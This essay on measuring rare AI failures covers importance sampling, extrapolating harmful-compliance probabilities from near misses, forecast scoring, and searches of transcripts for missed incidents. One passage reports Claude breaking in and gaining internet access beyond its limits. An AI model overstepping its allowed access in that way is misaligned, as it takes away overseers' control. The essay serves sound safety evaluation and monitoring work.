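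In an invented example, one session in 1,000 involves deleting a customer's files, and an AI agent deletes the wrong ones in one of every 1,000 such sessions. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. An evaluator tests 20,000 sessions, half of which involve deleting files, and sees ten failures. To correct for testing so many deletion sessions, she gives each failure a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so her estimate is 10 × 0.002/20,000, or one in a million. If she had chosen sessions at random, she would have needed about 10 million to see ten failures.

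This works only if the test can include every kind of case in which the agent fails, and if the evaluator knows how common each kind is. Suppose the agent also fails in five out of every million ordinary sessions, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then about six per million. But there is a 95% chance that none of these failures will appear in her 10,000 ordinary sessions, in which case she will still report about one per million. If one does appear, her estimate will jump to about 100 per million, so her estimates would be right on average even though almost none would be close to the true rate.

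Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures can be very concentrated. They varied the names and numbers in grade-school math problems, making about 100,000 versions of each. On a juggling problem, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Their program learned to pick versions the model was likely to fail, but still drew some at random so that every version could be selected. It needed up to 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to reach the same precision.

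The program needs some failures to learn from, so Kim and colleagues left out combinations of problem and model that produced too few. They also knew exactly how likely each version of a problem was, because they had made the versions themselves. An evaluator forecasting next year's failures has to guess what users will ask.

Evaluators can reweight a model's answers instead of the questions. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

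Angell and colleagues also repeatedly asked models the same 313 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each once with its most likely wording, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts per question. Counting questions with at least one harmful answer is very sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the questions even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge can't have been that unreliable on every model, because it flagged only 17.9% of the questions for Olmo 3 7B.

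Researchers found that rewording a question could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, even when the new wording wasn't an attack. A precise estimate of that rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the question in their own words.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reach rare cases in stages, without access to the model's internals. An evaluator might find the worst tenth of a set of prompts, generate more prompts that are at least as bad, find the worst tenth of those, and so on. Three rounds reach the worst one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. But a mathematical formula generated the prompts, and they warn readers not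 to treat these probabilities as estimates of how often the behavior occurs in use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. A model that refuses a harmful request once might comply if asked 10,000 times, so each request has its own probability of getting the model to comply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for every request in a test, then forecasts the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

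They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls linearly as that score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴. On the straight line through these two points, the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in requests, so the most dangerous of 10,000 should succeed with probability 10⁻², and the most dangerous of 100,000 with probability 10⁻¹. An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no failure, but could still warn that a set of 100,000 probably contains a request that succeeds about one time in ten.

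Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. To save computing power, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is a crude substitute for the probability of useful instructions. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and the larger sets of requests came from the same source as the smaller ones. Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead. They report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on questions they had held back.

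Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got less favorable results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user message marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 messages was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of only 2,050.

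They trace such errors to two assumptions: that the highest scores continue in a straight line, and that the test includes the kinds of request that will be most dangerous in use. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other requests, and the forecast is too low. No forecaster can fix this if common requests reveal little about how the model handles the rare ones.

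Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained models to fail more predictably. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that training a model against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of danger, so evaluators should also check the model with methods that weren't used in training.

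The shape of the tail is easy to misjudge too. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) estimated the tail index, which is higher when extreme values are more common relative to moderately high ones. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index for toxic answers by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard test of how well the curve fitted the pilot data had not revealed the problem. Some tails also looked heavy only because toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and they looked light after Zhou rescaled the scores.

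An alarming extrapolation is a good reason to look harder for a failure, but a reassuring one deserves less trust because leaving out a dangerous kind of request makes the forecast too low.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People look back at forecasts after a disaster. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, prosecutors put six scientists and a government official on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012, and the supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

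*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasts only when something extreme has happened rewards people who always predict calamity. In its simulation, a good forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an extremist adds 2.5 to each of the good forecaster's numbers. Over all 10,000 cases, the average error is 0.64 for the good forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among the 5% of cases with the highest outcomes, the average error is 1.35 for the good forecaster and 1.16 for the extremist.

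Judging AI evaluators only on the incidents that occurred can make an alarmist look better than a careful evaluator. Suppose companies release 100 models and four cause a serious incident. A careful evaluator gave ten models a 30% chance of an incident, including three of the four, and gave the rest 1%. An alarmist gave every model 90%. Brier scores measure the error in these forecasts, so lower is better. If an inquiry considers only the four incidents, the alarmist's average score is 0.01 and the careful evaluator's is 0.61. Over all 100 models, the alarmist scores 0.78 and the careful evaluator 0.03.

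Until a catastrophe happens, track records favor evaluators who always predict that none will. An evaluator who gives every model a 0% chance of catastrophe has a perfect Brier score up to that point, while a colleague who says 2% scores slightly worse on every model.

Lerch and colleagues recommend against selecting cases by their outcomes. Selecting them by forecast is fine, so an inquiry could examine every model that an evaluator rated above 20%. For forecasts of a quantity, they describe proper scores that give extra weight to extreme values but still count every case. In the simulation, the good forecaster again ranked ahead under these scores. But in several of their experiments, the ordinary scores distinguished better forecasts from worse ones at least as well, so evaluators may gain little from the weighting.

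### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A railroad's decision to hold its trains doesn't affect whether a tornado strikes, but a developer who hears that a model will fail can repair it. Jones and colleagues want developers to use their forecasts this way. If the repair works, the failure never appears, and the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers had already used the name "forecaster's dilemma" for forecasts that change the outcome, for example by influencing which products a company develops.

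An evaluator can deal with part of this problem by stating the condition for each forecast. Suppose she forecasts 20 failures per million conversations if the company releases the model unchanged, and two per million if the company makes a certain repair first. If the company releases the repaired model, it can check the second forecast. It can check the first by running the unrepaired version on a million similar conversations somewhere it can't do harm. About 20 failures would show that the warning was right. For mild failures, the company could also give the repaired version to a random half of its users and compare the two halves, but it shouldn't do this if the failures could kill people.

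Forecasts from simulated deployments, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, are conditional too, because OpenAI can compare them with real use only if it releases the model. If a company holds back the models with the worst forecasts, outsiders will see only the reassuring forecasts checked. The method might greatly exaggerate the danger of the models it held back, and outsiders couldn't tell from the record. An evaluator scored only on released models could even protect her record by predicting disaster whenever she was unsure. Limited trials of some held-back models, chosen at random from those safe enough to try, would reduce both problems.

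### Failures that nobody records

All these checks assume that somebody notices the failures. Finley's reporting stations didn't cover all of his districts. Murphy adds that Finley counted a tornado prediction as correct only if the funnel cloud's path was clearly inside the district during the forecast period.

Suppose the stations reported only half of the tornadoes, whether or not Finley had forecast them. His true record would then be 56 hits out of 100 tornado forecasts instead of 28, with 46 missed tornadoes instead of 23. He would still have predicted 55% of the tornadoes, but his tornado forecasts would have been right twice as often as the reports showed. If people had watched the sky more closely after a tornado forecast, the stations would have reported a larger share of the tornadoes he predicted than of those he didn't, and his hit rate would have looked too high. A company that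 searches hardest for the failures its evaluators predicted will overestimate their hit rate in the same way.

When Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins by Claude, it missed one of the four cases it now knows of. It had relied on AI agents for that search, partly because there were so many transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four cases.

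Finding all four again is encouraging, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A search that detects 60% of incidents would find all four about 13% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find than others, since somebody had already found them.

Evaluators can allow for missed failures if they know what fraction of failures their search detects. If that fraction is s and the search finds no failures in n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/(sn). For example, if a search detects half of failures and finds none in 1 million conversations, the limit is six per million. Evaluators can estimate s by planting made-up failures among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

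Evaluators can also estimate the total number of failures by comparing two independent searches. If one finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, then the first search found 15 of the other's 20, or 75%. Its 30 failures are therefore probably about 75% of the total, which suggests a total of about 40. If both searches overlook the same kinds of failure, the true total will be higher.

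### One evaluation claim written as three

Suppose an AI company announces, "In 1 million test conversations, our assistant never recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, so pharmacies can rely on it." This statement combines claims about consistency, quality and value.

The claim about consistency could read: "On March 1, our evaluators believed there was a 90% chance that the assistant would recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than three of every million conversations with pharmacy customers." To check it, an outside body would collect a private estimate from each evaluator before the company drafted its announcement, then compare these estimates with the published 90%. If the evaluators had written 60%, the announcement would be inconsistent, even if the assistant never recommended a dangerous dose.

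For quality, the company would have to predict what will happen: "From April to June, version 4 with its standard filters will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than three of every million conversations with pharmacy customers." Somebody outside the company would then count the failures. In 10 million conversations, the prediction would be right if fewer than 30 included a dangerous dose. Counting them would require an automated search, which could be tested by planting 200 made-up cases. If the search found 160 of those and 20 real failures, the real total would be about 25, which is too close to 30 to be sure that the company was right. One result also couldn't show that 90% was the right probability. The evaluators would have to make similar forecasts for many versions and be right about nine times in ten.

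The claim about value must specify a user: "A pharmacy chain will make a better decision about whether its pharmacists should check every answer if it reads our results." Before reading the results, the chain would write down its default policy, which here is to check every answer. After reading them, it would decide again and compare the costs of the two policies. Suppose a check costs 5 cents and prevents any harm, while a dangerous dose costs the chain $50,000 on average. Checking is then worthwhile if the assistant recommends a dangerous dose more than once in a million conversations. The company's test shows only that the rate is probably below three per million, so a cautious chain would keep checking every answer, and the results would have no value to it. To lower the upper limit to one per million, the company would need about 3 million test conversations without a dangerous dose.
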